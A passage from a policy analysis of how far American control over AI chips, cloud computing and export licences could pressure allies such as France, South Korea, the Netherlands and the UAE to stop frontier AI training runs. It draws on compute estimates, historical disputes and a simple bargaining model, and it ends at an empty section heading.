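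Both bills would also restrain American companies, which might make a demand on allies seem fairer. S. 4214 would halt the building and upgrading of AI data centres in the United States, but American laboratories could keep training in their existing ones, so an ally told to stop buying chips might not think the sacrifice equal. The superintelligence bill would pause advanced AI development in the United States until a new regulator had set rules, which is closer to the American limit that Schelling's theory calls for.

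## Measurements of allied dependence on American inputs

Before defying a threat, an ally needs to know how much it would lose in a cutoff (C in the earlier model). Washington needs to know the chance that a cutoff would stop the run (s). Researchers can partly measure both by counting the ally's chips, finding out who operates them and working out what could replace them.

### Who runs the data centres outside the United States

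A data centre in Poland is subject to Polish law. If an American company operates it, the United States can also claim authority over that company and could order it to drop a customer. *How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute?* (Richardson, Yi and colleagues, 2025) estimates how much of the world's computing American authorities could reach this way.

Richardson and colleagues searched for "sovereign compute projects" in 193 countries in 2024. They asked an AI search tool a standard question about each country and checked the results by hand. They found 775 existing and planned projects in 123 countries, worth $360 billion. Few projects publish how many chips they have, so the researchers used the money invested as a rough measure of computing capacity.

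American companies operated 18 per cent of the projects, but these accounted for 48 per cent of the investment. Among projects reported to involve AI, the American share of investment was 56 per cent. Projects operated by host-country companies accounted for 11 per cent of all investment, and those operated by Chinese companies for 5 per cent. The researchers found no operator for the other 36 per cent, so the true American share could be anywhere from 48 to 84 per cent. American companies accounted for 75 per cent of the investment with a known operator.

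Export controls reach further because they apply to the chips. American companies had a role, such as operator, owner or hardware supplier, in projects worth 93 per cent of the AI investment. Every AI project for which chip information was available used American designs.

The sample includes China and Russia, so these figures do not measure the dependence of allies alone. The data end in the third quarter of 2024, before much of the recent building boom, and a search for "sovereign" projects probably missed many commercial ones. Richardson and colleagues combined their result with an industry estimate that 54 per cent of the world's capacity is in the United States. They added 48 per cent of the remaining 46 per cent to reach an initial estimate that about 76 per cent of all computing is within reach of American jurisdiction.

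Jurisdiction does not guarantee control. If Washington told an American cloud company to cut off a French laboratory and Paris told it to carry on, the company's French subsidiary would face conflicting orders, as Dresser France did in 1982. It might find it harder to defy Washington than Dresser France did, because a cloud service can depend on software and staff in the United States. *AI supply chain country report* (Liu and Turobov, 2026) makes a similar point about the whole supply chain. It records where each company is headquartered separately from where it produces, and warns that neither alone gives a government control.

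### Government projects and the world's stock of chips

Many governments are paying for AI systems of their own. The Sovereign AI Index, compiled by CNAS (the Center for a New American Security), covers such projects outside the United States and China. The first edition, in April 2026, listed 139 projects in 56 jurisdictions, according to *Open Weights and Sovereign AI*, a post by consensusdrift, one of the index's compilers. CNAS's *Sovereign AI's Second Wave Is Coming Into View* (2026) put the total at 184 projects in 67 countries by mid-year.

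Most of these projects still depend on American companies. CNAS's *The Rise of Sovereign AI* reports that more than three-fifths disclose a foreign partner and that four-fifths of those have an American one, so about half of all projects have a known American partner. Nvidia supplies the chips for 45 per cent of the infrastructure projects. The share with no disclosed foreign partner rose from 31 to 37 per cent between April and August, but a project without a foreign partner can still buy American chips. CNAS counts projects rather than computing power, so a small language model and a national supercomputer each count as one.

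Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks the inputs to AI, has used customs records to estimate where AI chips went. Its *Geopolitics of AI* puts the United States' share of the AI computing power added since 2022 at 72 per cent and China's at about 10 per cent, which leaves about 18 per cent for all other countries. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) describes Britain, Germany and Japan as marginal in AI computing, though they once had some of the world's leading supercomputers.

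Cutting off one ally would cost American chipmakers little, because allies buy so few of the chips. *Tech race*, from the European Council on Foreign Relations, reports that American firms bought almost four-fifths of the world's AI chips in the first half of 2026. CNAS describes chip production as a binding constraint on new AI computing this year, so Nvidia could probably sell a blocked order to someone else. Washington's cost of acting, K, may therefore be well below the value of the order, which makes the threat more believable than it would be if chips were plentiful.

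### Four allied countries and their largest runs

France's Mistral is the clearest case of an allied developer that owns its hardware. It trained its largest model, Mistral Large 4, from scratch on 3,800 Nvidia Grace Blackwell chips in its own European data centres, and released a preview in October 2026. Clubic's *Avec Mistral Large 4, l'IA française ose défier GPT-6 Astra* reports that training took two months.

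Mistral has not said how much computation the run used, but the chips and the training time allow an estimate. Each chip can do at most about 2.3 × 10^15 operations a second on 16-bit numbers, though in practice chips achieve only a fraction of their peak speed, called the utilisation. At 35 per cent utilisation for 60 days, the run comes to about 1.6 × 10^25 operations, or up to twice that if it used 8-bit numbers. Epoch AI had estimated 2.1 × 10^25 for Mistral Large 2, released in 2024, so the company's largest run seems to have grown little in two years.

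*LG AI Research, SK Telecom, Upstage survive next cut in national AI* (Lee, 2026) reports that three teams remained after August in South Korea's state-backed competition among AI developers. SK Telecom bought its own chips for an earlier model, A.X K1. According to CNAS, it trained the model for about 73 days, first on 1,024 Nvidia H200s and later on 1,536. The model uses 33 billion of its parameters, or weights, for each token (a word or part of a word), and it trained on about 10 trillion tokens. Training takes roughly six operations per active parameter per token, so the run used about 6 × 33 billion × 10 trillion, or 2 × 10^24, operations.

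The South Korean government now plans to give each team about 1,000 of Nvidia's B200 chips. Seoul Shinmun's *‘국가대표 AI’ LG·SKT·업스테이지 3파전 압축… 모티프 ‘탈락’* (2026) reports that leasing them for six months costs about 40 billion won per team. A team that used all of them for a single six-month run could do about 1.3 × 10^25 operations.

Public figures for Cohere, Canada's leading developer, are mostly in dollars and megawatts. Global News' *Ottawa to invest up to $1.6B in Canadian AI firm Cohere* reports that the company has promised to commit at least C$1.7 billion to computing infrastructure by 2030 in return for a government investment of up to C$1.6 billion. Semafor's *Saudi AI champion HUMAIN to supply compute to Canada startup Cohere* reports that the Saudi company HUMAIN will provide at least 50 megawatts of computing from late 2027. At the same power per chip as Mistral's cluster, which uses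 about 10 megawatts, that would run about 20,000 similar chips. The deal makes Cohere less dependent on North American data centres, but BIS has required a licence for advanced chips going to Saudi Arabia since 2023, so Washington could block the supply there without restricting Canada.

Japan has disclosed more public funding for sovereign AI than any other American treaty ally, though CNAS cautions that such totals mix early plans with money already spent. Japan has no model on ECFR's list of the world's 64 best language models. Google DeepMind in London is probably the strongest laboratory in any allied country, but it belongs to an American company, so Washington could restrain it without export controls.

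The largest training run with a public estimate is still that of Grok 4, which xAI released in July 2025. Epoch AI estimates that it used about 5 × 10^26 operations and finds that frontier runs have grown about fivefold a year since 2020. Developers publish little about their newest runs, but if that trend has continued, the largest would now need about 5 × 10^27 operations.

| Training run | Operations | Share of Grok 4 |
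|---|---|---|
| SK Telecom's A.X K1 | 2 × 10^24 | 0.4% |
| Mistral Large 4 | 1.6 × 10^25 | 3% |
| 50,000 chips for 90 days (invented) | 1.4 × 10^26 | 27% |
| Grok 4 | 5 × 10^26 | 100% |
| Frontier in December 2026, if the trend held | 5 × 10^27 | 1,000% |

The gap in model capability is much smaller. ECFR judges Mistral Large 4 to be roughly a year behind its American competitors and similar to GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025. The best Korean model was 19 points behind the leader in January and 16 points behind in August on an index of general ability from the testing firm Artificial Analysis, according to Newspim's *독자 AI모델 업스테이지·SKT·LG 3곳 다음 단계 진출…모티프는 고배* (2026). The best Korean model in August, with a score of 47, came from Motif, the team that the government then dropped.

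None of these developers is yet planning a run large enough to give Washington much reason to stop it. The threat matters for the larger runs they might attempt with far more chips, and for any smaller run that produces a dangerous capability.

### Installed chips and new supply

The invented laboratory from the opening example has 50,000 chips in place and 50,000 on order. If each chip can do 10^15 operations a second, about the speed of an H100, then at 35 per cent utilisation the installed half can do:

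50,000 × 10^15 × 0.35 × 90 days × 86,400 seconds ≈ 1.4 × 10^26 operations

This would have been among the largest training runs in February 2025. Epoch AI dates the first model trained with more than 10^26 FLOP to that month and expects about 30 such models by the start of 2027. The same chips would take about 11 months to match the training compute of Grok 4. A run of 5 × 10^27 FLOP would take them almost nine years, or almost four if they were as fast as Mistral's chips. A laboratory with this stock would therefore be well behind the frontier of late 2026, and even the full order of 100,000 chips would not be enough to catch up.

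Suppose instead that, on the day deliveries stop, a laboratory has enough chips to complete a frontier run in 90 days. The table shows how long a new frontier run would later take on the same chips if frontier runs keep growing fivefold a year or slow to 2.5-fold. The slower rate matches the growth in the computing power of the chips sold each quarter, according to Epoch AI's *AI chips*. Training runs can grow faster than that only while developers train for longer or give training a larger share of their chips.

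| Time since the cutoff | Frontier grows 5× a year | Frontier grows 2.5× a year |
|---|---|---|
| None | 90 days | 90 days |
| 6 months | 201 days | 142 days |
| 12 months | 450 days | 225 days |
| 18 months | 1,006 days | 356 days |

If the laboratory will accept a 180-day run, the cutoff prevents it from keeping up after about five months at the faster rate and nine months at the slower. Its competitors have also been lengthening their runs. Epoch AI attributes about a third of the growth in training compute since 2018 to longer training times, so a frontier laboratory may have little room left to extend its own. The laboratory also needs chips to serve customers and test ideas. If it uses half its stock for those purposes, every figure in the table doubles.

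A cutoff that starts after the chips have arrived could therefore stop the run after next, but the laboratory could still train a model of today's size at any time. Stopping later runs would be enough if Washington wanted to keep an ally from taking the lead, but it would not help if Washington feared an ability that a run of today's size could produce.

Mistral depends heavily on new chip deliveries because it has few chips and plans a large expansion. It trained Large 4 on chips bought with its second large funding round. In October the chips from its third round were still a few weeks from delivery, according to Journal du Net's *Mistral dévoile Mistral Large 4 et sa recette magique*, and it had just closed a fourth round of €3 billion. The company wants a gigawatt of computing for its customers and its research, about 100 times the power of the cluster that trained Large 4. If Washington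 blocked deliveries now, Mistral could repeat its latest run but could not carry out the expansion its investors have paid for, so a threat would have more force against that expansion than against any run it could do today.

### Rented computing and control over owned chips

A laboratory that rents its chips has no such delay before a cutoff affects it. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* reports that most frontier developers do not own the chips they use. Epoch AI estimates that five American companies held 71 per cent of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025. A developer that lost its account with one of them would struggle to find as much capacity elsewhere, especially if the US government warned the other four against supplying it.

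Suppose a laboratory owns 30,000 of its 50,000 chips and rents the rest from an American cloud company, which closes the account halfway through a 90-day run. The remaining work is 45 days on 50,000 chips, or 2.25 million chip-days. The laboratory's own chips can do that in 75 days, so the run finishes 30 days late. If the laboratory had rented all its chips, the run would stop that day, and the laboratory would lose the partly trained model unless it had saved a recent copy of the weights elsewhere.

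The nationality of the chips' owner therefore matters more than whether the developer rents or buys. A Korean team that leases B200s from a Korean company has much the same protection as one that owns them. A team that rents Nvidia chips in Korea from an American company has less protection, even if the chips are in the same building.

Washington has far less control over chips that an ally owns and runs itself. One proposal, intended mainly to catch smugglers, would have chips prove their location. A server in a known place sends the chip a coded message that only that chip can answer, and times the reply. Since nothing travels faster than light, a reply within two milliseconds means the chip is less than 300 kilometres away. Washington would learn little about an allied laboratory this way, because the address is usually public. The check would not reveal what the chip was computing, and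 it could stop the chip only if the maker had designed it to shut down without regular authorisation. Nvidia said in August 2025 that its chips had no such "kill switch" and should not have one.

Cutting off software support would put pressure on a laboratory only slowly. The drivers and libraries on a cluster keep working without updates, and an operator can refuse an update it does not trust. The laboratory would eventually face security holes and trouble with newer programs, but it would hardly need an update to finish a run already under way.

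Repairs matter a little more. Suppose 10 per cent of the chips fail for good each year and the laboratory can't replace them. Its stock falls from 50,000 to 45,000 after one year and 40,500 after two, so a run that once took 90 days takes 100 and then 111. This effect is small compared with the growth of frontier runs. A shortage of network switches or cooling parts could be worse, since one failure can idle dozens of working chips, but a laboratory that expected a shortage could stock up on spares.

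Richardson and colleagues point out that the best way to reach installed chips is through the company that operates them. They expect the United States to have to negotiate such claims with the host country. In a dispute over a training run, the host might be the government that had just refused the American demand.

### Substitutes for American supply

An ally that wanted large numbers of non-American chips would have few suppliers to choose from. The main alternative to American designs is China's Huawei, which Epoch AI expects to produce less than 4 per cent as much AI computing power as Nvidia in 2026. That figure could fall to about 1 per cent by 2028 if Huawei cannot get foreign memory. Chinese developers are short of chips themselves and would probably take most of Huawei's output. BIS also warned in May 2025 that using Huawei's Ascend chips anywhere could break American rules, so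 an ally that switched to them would risk further penalties.

South Korea has its own chip designers, including FuriosaAI, which has worked with Upstage, and Rebellions, which belongs to SK Telecom's consortium. SK Telecom still trained A.X K1 on Nvidia hardware. Korean-designed chips could run some finished models, which would free Nvidia chips for training, but the designers would still need factories that use American technology.

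Open-weight models are a better substitute because nobody can withdraw them after publication. The strongest are mostly Chinese. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* places the best open-weight model, GLM-5.3 from the Chinese company Z.ai, six to seven months behind closed models in cyber capabilities. An allied laboratory could start from such a model and use its limited computing power to improve it.

Tests of another Chinese model, Kimi K3, suggest that a model only months behind the leaders can still be much weaker at the hardest tasks. Woodward and Rogoyski describe a July 2026 assessment by British and American government institutes. On 41 recent vulnerabilities in a widely used piece of software, Kimi K3 never achieved the most serious kind of break-in, while the best closed models achieved it on an average of 20. In a simulated company network, Kimi K3 completed the whole attack in one of ten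 attempts, while the strongest closed models did so in six or seven. Woodward and Rogoyski also think that relying on open-weight models carries more political risk than people commonly assume. An allied government might hesitate to build its public services or defence on a Chinese model, and Washington would probably object if it did.

A laboratory can also try to get more from the chips it has. Mistral's scientists told Journal du Net that they had used between a third and half as many chips as most Chinese laboratories. They credited their success mainly to reinforcement learning, in which the model practises tasks and the training rewards good results. If the estimates above are right, training Large 4 took about a thirtieth of the computation used for Grok 4, but the model is only about a year behind the American leaders.

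A model of a given ability needs less hardware each year, which makes it harder for Washington to limit what an ally can build by restricting chips. These efficiency gains are less useful for reaching the frontier, since the leading companies can adopt many of the same methods and apply them to far more chips. Mistral's scientists said that scaling up depends on computing power, and that a shortage of it had kept the company from releasing models more often. An ally that wants good models for its hospitals and armed forces may find substitutes adequate, but one that wants to lead the field still needs American chips.

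### What the United States needs from its allies

American companies design most AI chips but depend on allies to make them. According to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*, one Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes almost every leading AI chip. TSMC buys its most advanced lithography machines from the Dutch company ASML, and Japanese companies supply other machines and photoresist, the light-sensitive coating used to print circuits on silicon. South Korea's SK Hynix and Samsung make most high-bandwidth memory. If any of these supplies stopped for long, Nvidia would have fewer chips to sell to anyone.

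Allied cutoffs, like an American one, would do damage at different speeds. Withholding new lithography machines would delay future factories but leave existing ones running, although ASML could do harm sooner by refusing to service its machines. Factories use photoresist continuously and can't store it indefinitely, so a Japanese ban could hurt within months. Cutting off Korean memory would probably delay finished AI chips even sooner. TSMC could halt the supply of new chips most directly.

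China's imports give a rough idea of how much Dutch and Japanese suppliers matter. ECFR calculates that the Netherlands supplied 21 per cent of the chipmaking equipment China imported in 2024, and Japan 30 per cent. Together with the other G7 and EU countries, South Korea and Taiwan, they supplied 81 per cent, worth $38 billion. The figures show how few countries a buyer can turn to, but they do not measure American dependence, because the United States makes much of its own equipment.

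An ally that used this power against the United States would hurt itself badly. TSMC earns most of its revenue from American customers, and Taiwan depends on American weapons. Korean memory makers would lose some of their best customers, and the shortage of AI chips would reach Korean laboratories too. ASML's most advanced machines contain light sources made in California, so Washington could answer a Dutch ban by withholding parts. ECFR also warns that restrictions encourage the customer to develop its own suppliers. Washington would know that an allied government would need a stronger reason than one laboratory's training run to accept this damage.

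A milder response would be more credible. The Netherlands, Japan and South Korea restrict some sales to China partly because Washington asks them to, and they could relax those restrictions. Doing so would increase their companies' sales and damage a policy that Washington cares about more than most training runs.

Even a small chance of retaliation can change a close decision. In the earlier example, carrying out the threat brought benefits of 20 and losses of 15. If Washington saw a one-in-ten chance of retaliation that would add losses of 60, its expected losses would rise by 6 to 21, and it would do better to back down.

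Canada and France have AI developers but lack this protection because neither has comparable control over chip production. However, ASML, a Dutch company with influence in Washington, led the September 2025 funding round for France's Mistral, which gives it a reason to oppose a cutoff. The Netherlands and Taiwan control essential supplies but have no developer near the frontier. South Korea has both, so a threat against one of its laboratories would carry the most risk for Washington.

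## Chip supply as bargaining leverage over partners, 2018 to 2026

Chip counts show how much an ally could lose, but not whether Washington is willing to inflict the loss. Since 2018 the United States has pressed partners over Dutch and Japanese sales of chipmaking tools to China, the United Arab Emirates' access to AI chips, and foreign taxes and rules on American technology companies. In 2026 it drafted a plan to license AI chips worldwide. In these disputes it never asked anyone to stop training a model, but they show which threats it tends to carry out and what partners have conceded.

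### Chipmaking tools for China

In 2018 the Dutch government licensed ASML to sell a Chinese customer its most advanced machine, which prints circuits with extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light. *Trump administration pressed Dutch hard to cancel China chip-equipment sale* (Alper, Sterling and Nellis, 2020) reports that American officials first looked for a way to block the $150 million sale themselves. The Commerce Department audited the machine and found that American parts made up too little of its value for US law to apply.

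The United States therefore had to persuade the Dutch. American defence officials met their Dutch counterparts several times, and Secretary of State Mike Pompeo raised the sale with Prime Minister Mark Rutte in June 2019. Rutte received an intelligence report at the White House in July on what could happen if China acquired the technology. ASML's licence had expired unused on 30 June, and the Dutch government did not renew it.

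Alper and colleagues report no explicit threat, so the intelligence may have convinced the Dutch, or the Dutch may have wanted to avoid a quarrel with the United States, which protects them. The concession was also small. ASML lost the sale of one machine and still expected its Chinese sales to grow in 2020 because it could go on shipping older equipment.

In October 2022 the United States restricted its own companies' sales of advanced chipmaking tools to China and pressed Japan and the Netherlands to follow. Both partly matched the American controls in 2023. Park writes that the decision was controversial in Tokyo, where some politicians and business leaders feared Chinese retaliation and the loss of Chinese customers. Still, both governments shared some of Washington's concern about China, and American companies were already bearing a similar cost.

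The next round of bargaining went worse for the United States. By April 2024 the Biden administration wanted the Dutch to stop companies from servicing machines that Chinese customers had bought before the Dutch controls took effect, according to Fortune's *US widens chip controls, leans on Netherlands to stop fixing chipmaking machines* (2024). In July Quartz reported that American officials had told the Japanese and Dutch governments that, unless they tightened their controls, the United States might use the foreign direct product rule to directly restrict Tokyo Electron's and ASML's sales to China.

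Within weeks of warning Japan and the Netherlands, Washington was planning to exempt them from its new chip export rules, as Bloomberg Law's *ASML, Tokyo Electron Dodge New US Chip Export Rules, For Now* (2024) reported on 31 July. RTÉ added that South Korea would be exempt too. *U.S. preps China chip curbs that stop short of early proposals* (Hawkins, 2024) calls the warning a "hardball negotiation tactic" that Japan and the Netherlands regarded as draconian. In September the Dutch government did start requiring its own licences for two older types of ASML machines, but Washington already controlled their sale. By late November neither the Japanese nor the Dutch government wanted to go much further before Donald Trump returned to office, and the rules Washington was preparing still exempted both countries.

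The approaching change of president gave the allies a reason to wait, and American toolmakers were lobbying against tougher controls on their own sales. The threat itself was also weak, because Washington was proposing to ban the same sales that it wanted Japan and the Netherlands to ban, not to withhold anything from them. If they had defied it, they would at worst have lost those sales and some control over their own trade policy.

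In the earlier model, suppose the sales are worth 10 to the ally and an American ban would cost it 11. Even if complying ruled out a ban (q = 0), the ally would do better to comply only if p, the chance of a ban if it made the sales, was above 10/11, or about 0.91. A threat to cut off a laboratory's chips can be much stronger because the penalty can be several times the value of the training run.

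In 2026 the pressure moved to Congress. According to IO+'s *ASML caught between US and China over MATCH Act* (2026), a bipartisan bill, the MATCH Act, would stop ASML from selling or servicing chipmaking machines in China, putting up to $9 billion in sales at risk. Allied governments would have 150 days to bring their own controls into line. IO+'s *Dutch reject US MATCH act over ASML export controls* (2026) reports that the Dutch government objected on grounds of sovereignty and preferred to decide on licences case by case. Stanciuc's *Netherlands calls US bid to curb ASML exports unacceptable* (2026) reports that the government called the bill's reach unacceptable between partners.

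In early December Prime Minister Rob Jetten announced that he would appeal directly to Congress over the MATCH Act, according to The Hague Insider's *Dutch Prime Minister Jetten takes fight over MATCH Act and ASML* (2026). He would have little reason to do that if he thought the bill was a bluff. The Dutch reaction fits Schelling's argument that a threat is more believable when it is written into law than when it is left to an official's discretion, although the bill has not passed and more money is at stake than before.

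### The United Arab Emirates

The UAE has no mutual defence treaty with the United States, but Washington named it a Major Defense Partner in September 2024. Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed al Nahyan, the national security adviser and the president's brother, controls the country's main AI company, G42. American officials worried about G42's ties to China, including its use of Huawei equipment.

Since 2023 BIS has required a licence to send advanced AI chips to the UAE, so it could put pressure on G42 by not approving applications. In December 2023 G42's chief executive, Peng Xiao, told the Financial Times that the company was phasing out Chinese hardware because it could not work with both the US and China. In April 2024 Microsoft invested $1.5 billion in G42 under an agreement that gave security assurances to the US and UAE governments.

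G42 is the clearest recent case of a company changing its behaviour to get American chips. It also had commercial reasons to change, since Nvidia's chips were better than Huawei's and Microsoft was a valuable partner. Emirati officials spent the last two years of the Biden administration lobbying for more chips and were still waiting for that reward when Biden left office.

President Trump's administration wanted investment as well. Under a framework agreed in May 2025, the UAE promised to match its own AI building with investment in American data centres. Tom's Hardware's *New Commerce Department AI export rules could be seismic change for CSPs* describes the terms as one dollar in the United States for every dollar spent at home, which in effect doubled the price of the hardware. Large approvals came six months later, in November 2025, when the Commerce Department authorised G42 to buy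 the equivalent of up to 35,000 of Nvidia's GB300 chips. In a statement on the approval, republished in AI Spectrum India's *G42 receives U.S. approval for advanced AI chip exports*, Peng promised to keep matching in the United States whatever G42 built in the UAE.

The UAE accepted security conditions too. G42 runs its American chips under a compliance system that follows Commerce Department guidelines. After talks in March 2026, the State Department promised continued access to chips "with demonstrable security compliance", according to Bloomberg Government's *US, UAE to 'Deepen' AI Export Controls Talks After Joint Meeting* (2026).

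When BIS exempted approved Emirati buyers from chip licence requirements in July 2026, its announcement, *Department of Commerce Eases Export Controls for UAE* (2026), cited the UAE's support in the war against Iran. *U.A.E. Rewarded With Coveted AI Chips for Supporting U.S. War in Iran*, a Wall Street Journal report published by Hindustan Times, says the UAE had carried out dozens of airstrikes and intercepted hundreds of missiles. After the war began, Emirati officials renewed their lobbying and found the White House more receptive.

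The same report gives another possible explanation. Four days before Trump's second inauguration, Tahnoon and others agreed to pay $500 million for 49 per cent of World Liberty Financial, a cryptocurrency company the Trump family had recently started. Democrats in Congress have called this a serious conflict of interest, which the White House denies. The UAE has also promised to invest $1.4 trillion in the United States. Because so many favours were exchanged, nobody outside the negotiations can say how much any one of them contributed to the supply of chips.

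The July rule also added a requirement that G42 and its cloud division, Core42, become American companies by 6 April 2027 or apply again for their approved status, according to the Federal Register's *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates* (2026). EnterpriseAM's *Will G42 become a US company?* (2026) reports that American export-control lawyers had never seen such a clause and did not know whether registering in an American state would be enough or whether G42 would have to sell a majority stake.

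The demand that G42 become an American company comes closest, of all the demands in these disputes, to asking a partner to give up its own AI capability. G42 sells "sovereign AI" to governments and companies that want computing beyond the reach of foreign law. If it were American, it would have to hand over data to American police with a warrant, wherever the data was stored. The US government could also give it orders without using export controls, as it can with Google DeepMind in London. But G42 could keep its chips, staff and training runs, so the UAE would lose control of the company more than the technology.

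The clause may record an Emirati offer, since Emirati officials had indicated in the months before the rule that G42 planned to become a mostly American-owned company. EnterpriseAM suggests that Washington may instead want a date on which to check for leaks to China, something to trade for more investment, or a stake of its own, like the one it took in the chipmaker Intel. The UAE also has influence. Microsoft and the American private equity firm Silver Lake own shares in G42, and the UAE has invested in Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI.

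The deadline strengthens Washington's bargaining position. According to Steptoe's *Department of Commerce Upgrades the UAE to Favorable Export Control Status*, the companies' approval ends automatically unless BIS gives notice otherwise, so Washington can carry out its threat by doing nothing. The threat is still mild, because if the approval lapsed, suppliers would need licences to ship to G42, and BIS currently presumes that it will grant them.

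### The August 2025 threat over digital taxes

On 25 August 2025 President Trump put every country with digital taxes, laws or regulations "on notice" in a Truth Social post. Unless they removed these measures, he wrote, he would impose substantial additional tariffs and "institute Export restrictions on our Highly Protected Technology and Chips". He did not name a country, set a date or say which chips he meant.

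The United States did not impose the chip restrictions on Britain, France, Italy or Spain, although all four had digital services taxes, which mainly fall on large American companies. In a July 2026 Federal Register notice, BIS listed the groups of countries for which it was enforcing its licence requirement on advanced chips, and none of the four was in those groups. The November 2026 rule also left them free to buy chips for ordinary use.

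No government is known to have repealed a tax or rule because of Trump's threat to restrict chip exports. Canada dropped its digital services tax in June 2025, two months before the threat, after Trump broke off trade talks. Britain and France were still collecting theirs at the end of the year. Less than two weeks after the threat, the European Commission fined Google €2.95 billion for abusing its position in online advertising. Trump responded by threatening a trade investigation that could lead to tariffs, but did not repeat the threat about chips.

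Some governments may have quietly dropped plans for new taxes. Such decisions would be hard to detect, as Miller found with nuclear programmes. Even then, the tariffs would be a more likely cause than the threat to chip supply, because Trump was already imposing tariffs on many countries and had never cut off an ally's chips. The demand was also so broad that a government could not easily tell which of its laws would count as discriminatory, and the EU could hardly repeal most of its digital regulation at once.

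### The draft licensing plan of March 2026

On 26 February 2026 the Commerce Department sent other agencies a draft rule that would have required American permission for almost every export of AI chips, to allies as well as everyone else. Alper and Nellis, who reported on the draft for Reuters on 5 March, describe conditions that became stricter as the number of chips increased:

| Size of installation | Main condition in the draft |
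|---|---|
| Under 1,000 chips | Possible exemption, with monitoring and software to prevent clustering |
| Up to 100,000 | Assurances from the buyer's government to Washington |
| Up to 200,000 | Possible visits from American export-control officials |
| 200,000 or more | Investment in American AI data centres, or security guarantees |

Bloomberg Government's *US Mulls Requiring Permits for Global Nvidia, AMD AI Chip Sales* (2026) noted that the permit plan would have given Washington broad control over whether other countries could build facilities for training AI models. At the speed and utilisation assumed earlier for Mistral's chips, a cluster at the plan's 1,000-chip threshold could do about 6 × 10^24 operations in 90 days, well under half the estimate for Mistral Large 4. A cluster at the 200,000-chip threshold could do about 1.3 × 10^27 in the same time, two and a half times the estimate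 for Grok 4. Almost any allied developer that wanted to reach the frontier would therefore have had to meet the plan's strictest conditions.

Under the draft rule, Mistral would have needed a licence for the 3,800 chips it already uses. The gigawatt of computing it wants would power about 380,000 similar chips, so its government or investors might also have had to pay for data centres in the United States. Published accounts of the draft include no limit on what a buyer could train. But once the rule was in force, an official who wanted to stop a training run could have delayed a licence without having to write a new rule or find a legal ground for a letter.

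The Commerce Department withdrew the draft on 13 March, 15 days after posting it for review, and gave no reason. A former official told Freifeld (2026) that the withdrawal probably reflected differing views within the administration. Another official said the text "was always a draft and remains a draft", according to EMSNow's *US Commerce Department withdraws planned rule on AI chip exports*. Three days later the department launched the American AI Exports Program to promote American AI abroad. Fudan University describes the program as a separate initiative, not a replacement for the draft.

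No partner had to respond, so the episode is not evidence of how allies behave under pressure. It does show that officials were willing to consider requiring licences for chips exported to close allies and charging for access, though the idea was dropped within two weeks of review by other agencies. The Commerce Department had said on 5 March that it was discussing how to formalise the approach it had taken with Saudi Arabia and the UAE. It kept that approach in the Gulf, but the November rule did not extend it to Europe, Japan or South Korea.

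### What partners gave up, and when

| Episode | American demand | Penalty | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| ASML's EUV sale, 2018–19 | Cancel one sale | None stated | Dutch licence lapsed |
| Japan and the Netherlands, 2022–23 | Restrict tool sales to China | None stated publicly | Both partly matched US controls |
| Japan and the Netherlands, 2024 | Tighten controls, limit servicing | A direct US ban on the sales | Mostly refused; Washington planned to exempt them |
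| G42, 2023–24 | Drop Chinese suppliers | Chip licences withheld or delayed | G42 agreed; chips came slowly |
| UAE, 2025–26 | Invest in the United States | Chip licences withheld or delayed | UAE agreed; access improved |
| Digital taxes and rules, 2025 | Repeal them | Tariffs and chip restrictions | No known repeal over chips; no chip restrictions |
| Draft licensing plan, 2026 | Assurances, inspections, investment | No licence | Withdrawn before it took effect |
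| G42, 2026–27 | Become an American company or reapply | End of licence-free access | Undecided |

Washington got what it wanted from the UAE, where it already had a licence requirement and could withhold chips by leaving applications unanswered. In 2024 and 2025 it threatened close allies with new restrictions but did not impose them. The March draft, which would have imposed new requirements on almost everyone, was not put into effect either. Delaying a licence takes an official almost no effort, while a new restriction on an ally has to get past other departments, American companies and the ally's diplomats. Britain, France, Japan and South Korea buy chips for ordinary use without individual licences, so Washington would need a new restriction to carry out a threat against one of their laboratories.

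BIS did withdraw Samsung's and SK Hynix's exemptions for their factories in China in August 2025, and it imposed licence requirements on Thailand and Singapore in November 2026. Both decisions were about China, the issue on which American agencies and Congress agree most easily. They would probably agree less at first about an allied training run, unless officials could argue that China was likely to steal the model.

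The episodes also provide little evidence about chip threats against treaty allies. The Netherlands and Japan faced pressure over chipmaking tools, but nobody is known to have threatened their chip supply. The only openly stated chip threat against treaty allies was in the August 2025 post, and it failed.

### Whether small concessions predict a large one

There is some reason to think these results would carry over to a training run. G42 changed its suppliers and the UAE agreed to pay for data centres in another country, which suggests that access to American chips is valuable enough to change a rich government's plans. Washington also showed that it could keep a partner waiting a long time for chips while American companies lost sales. An allied government that watched this would have reason to raise its estimate of p.

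But the UAE made its concessions in order to get more AI. It gave up Huawei hardware to get better hardware, and it paid for American data centres so that it could fill its own. Agreeing to stop training would instead make the chips themselves less useful. In the original example, the ally stopped because (p − q) × C was 16 and the run was worth only 10. Suppose the demand is for a lasting limit, and half of C, the loss of 40 from a cutoff, comes from no longer being able to train frontier models. The ally would lose that half whether or not it complied, so only 20 depends on its choice. The expected loss from continuing falls to (0.5 − 0.1) × 20 = 8, which is less than the 10 the run is worth, so the ally continues.

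Compromise over a training run would be harder than over investment or tool sales, but not impossible. A run can be delayed, made smaller or moved to a more secure site, which would leave some room for a deal if Washington's concern was theft. A partial concession would be of little use if officials thought the model itself was too dangerous to exist.

Another difference is that nearly all of the successful demands concerned China. The United States asked partners to deny something to a country that many of them also distrust, and it was restricting its own companies in the same way. A demand that an ally stop a training run would favour American developers unless they stopped too.

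Concessions have also led to new demands. The Netherlands gave up one EUV sale in 2019 and restricted some older machines in 2023. It then faced a request to limit repairs, and now faces a bill that would stop ASML from selling or servicing any machines in China. G42 dropped its Chinese suppliers and the UAE promised matching investments, but under the latest rule the company should become American. Washington can reply that China's abilities grew and that the UAE received something for each step. An ally deciding whether to stop a training run would still have reason to expect another demand later, which raises both q and F, the future harm from having given way.

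Judging by this record, Washington could probably get better security, inspections or a short delay by threatening to withhold chips from an ally that was waiting for a large delivery, especially if it offered more chips in return. The record gives much less reason to expect that such a threat would make an ally abandon frontier training.

### The argument over using chips this way

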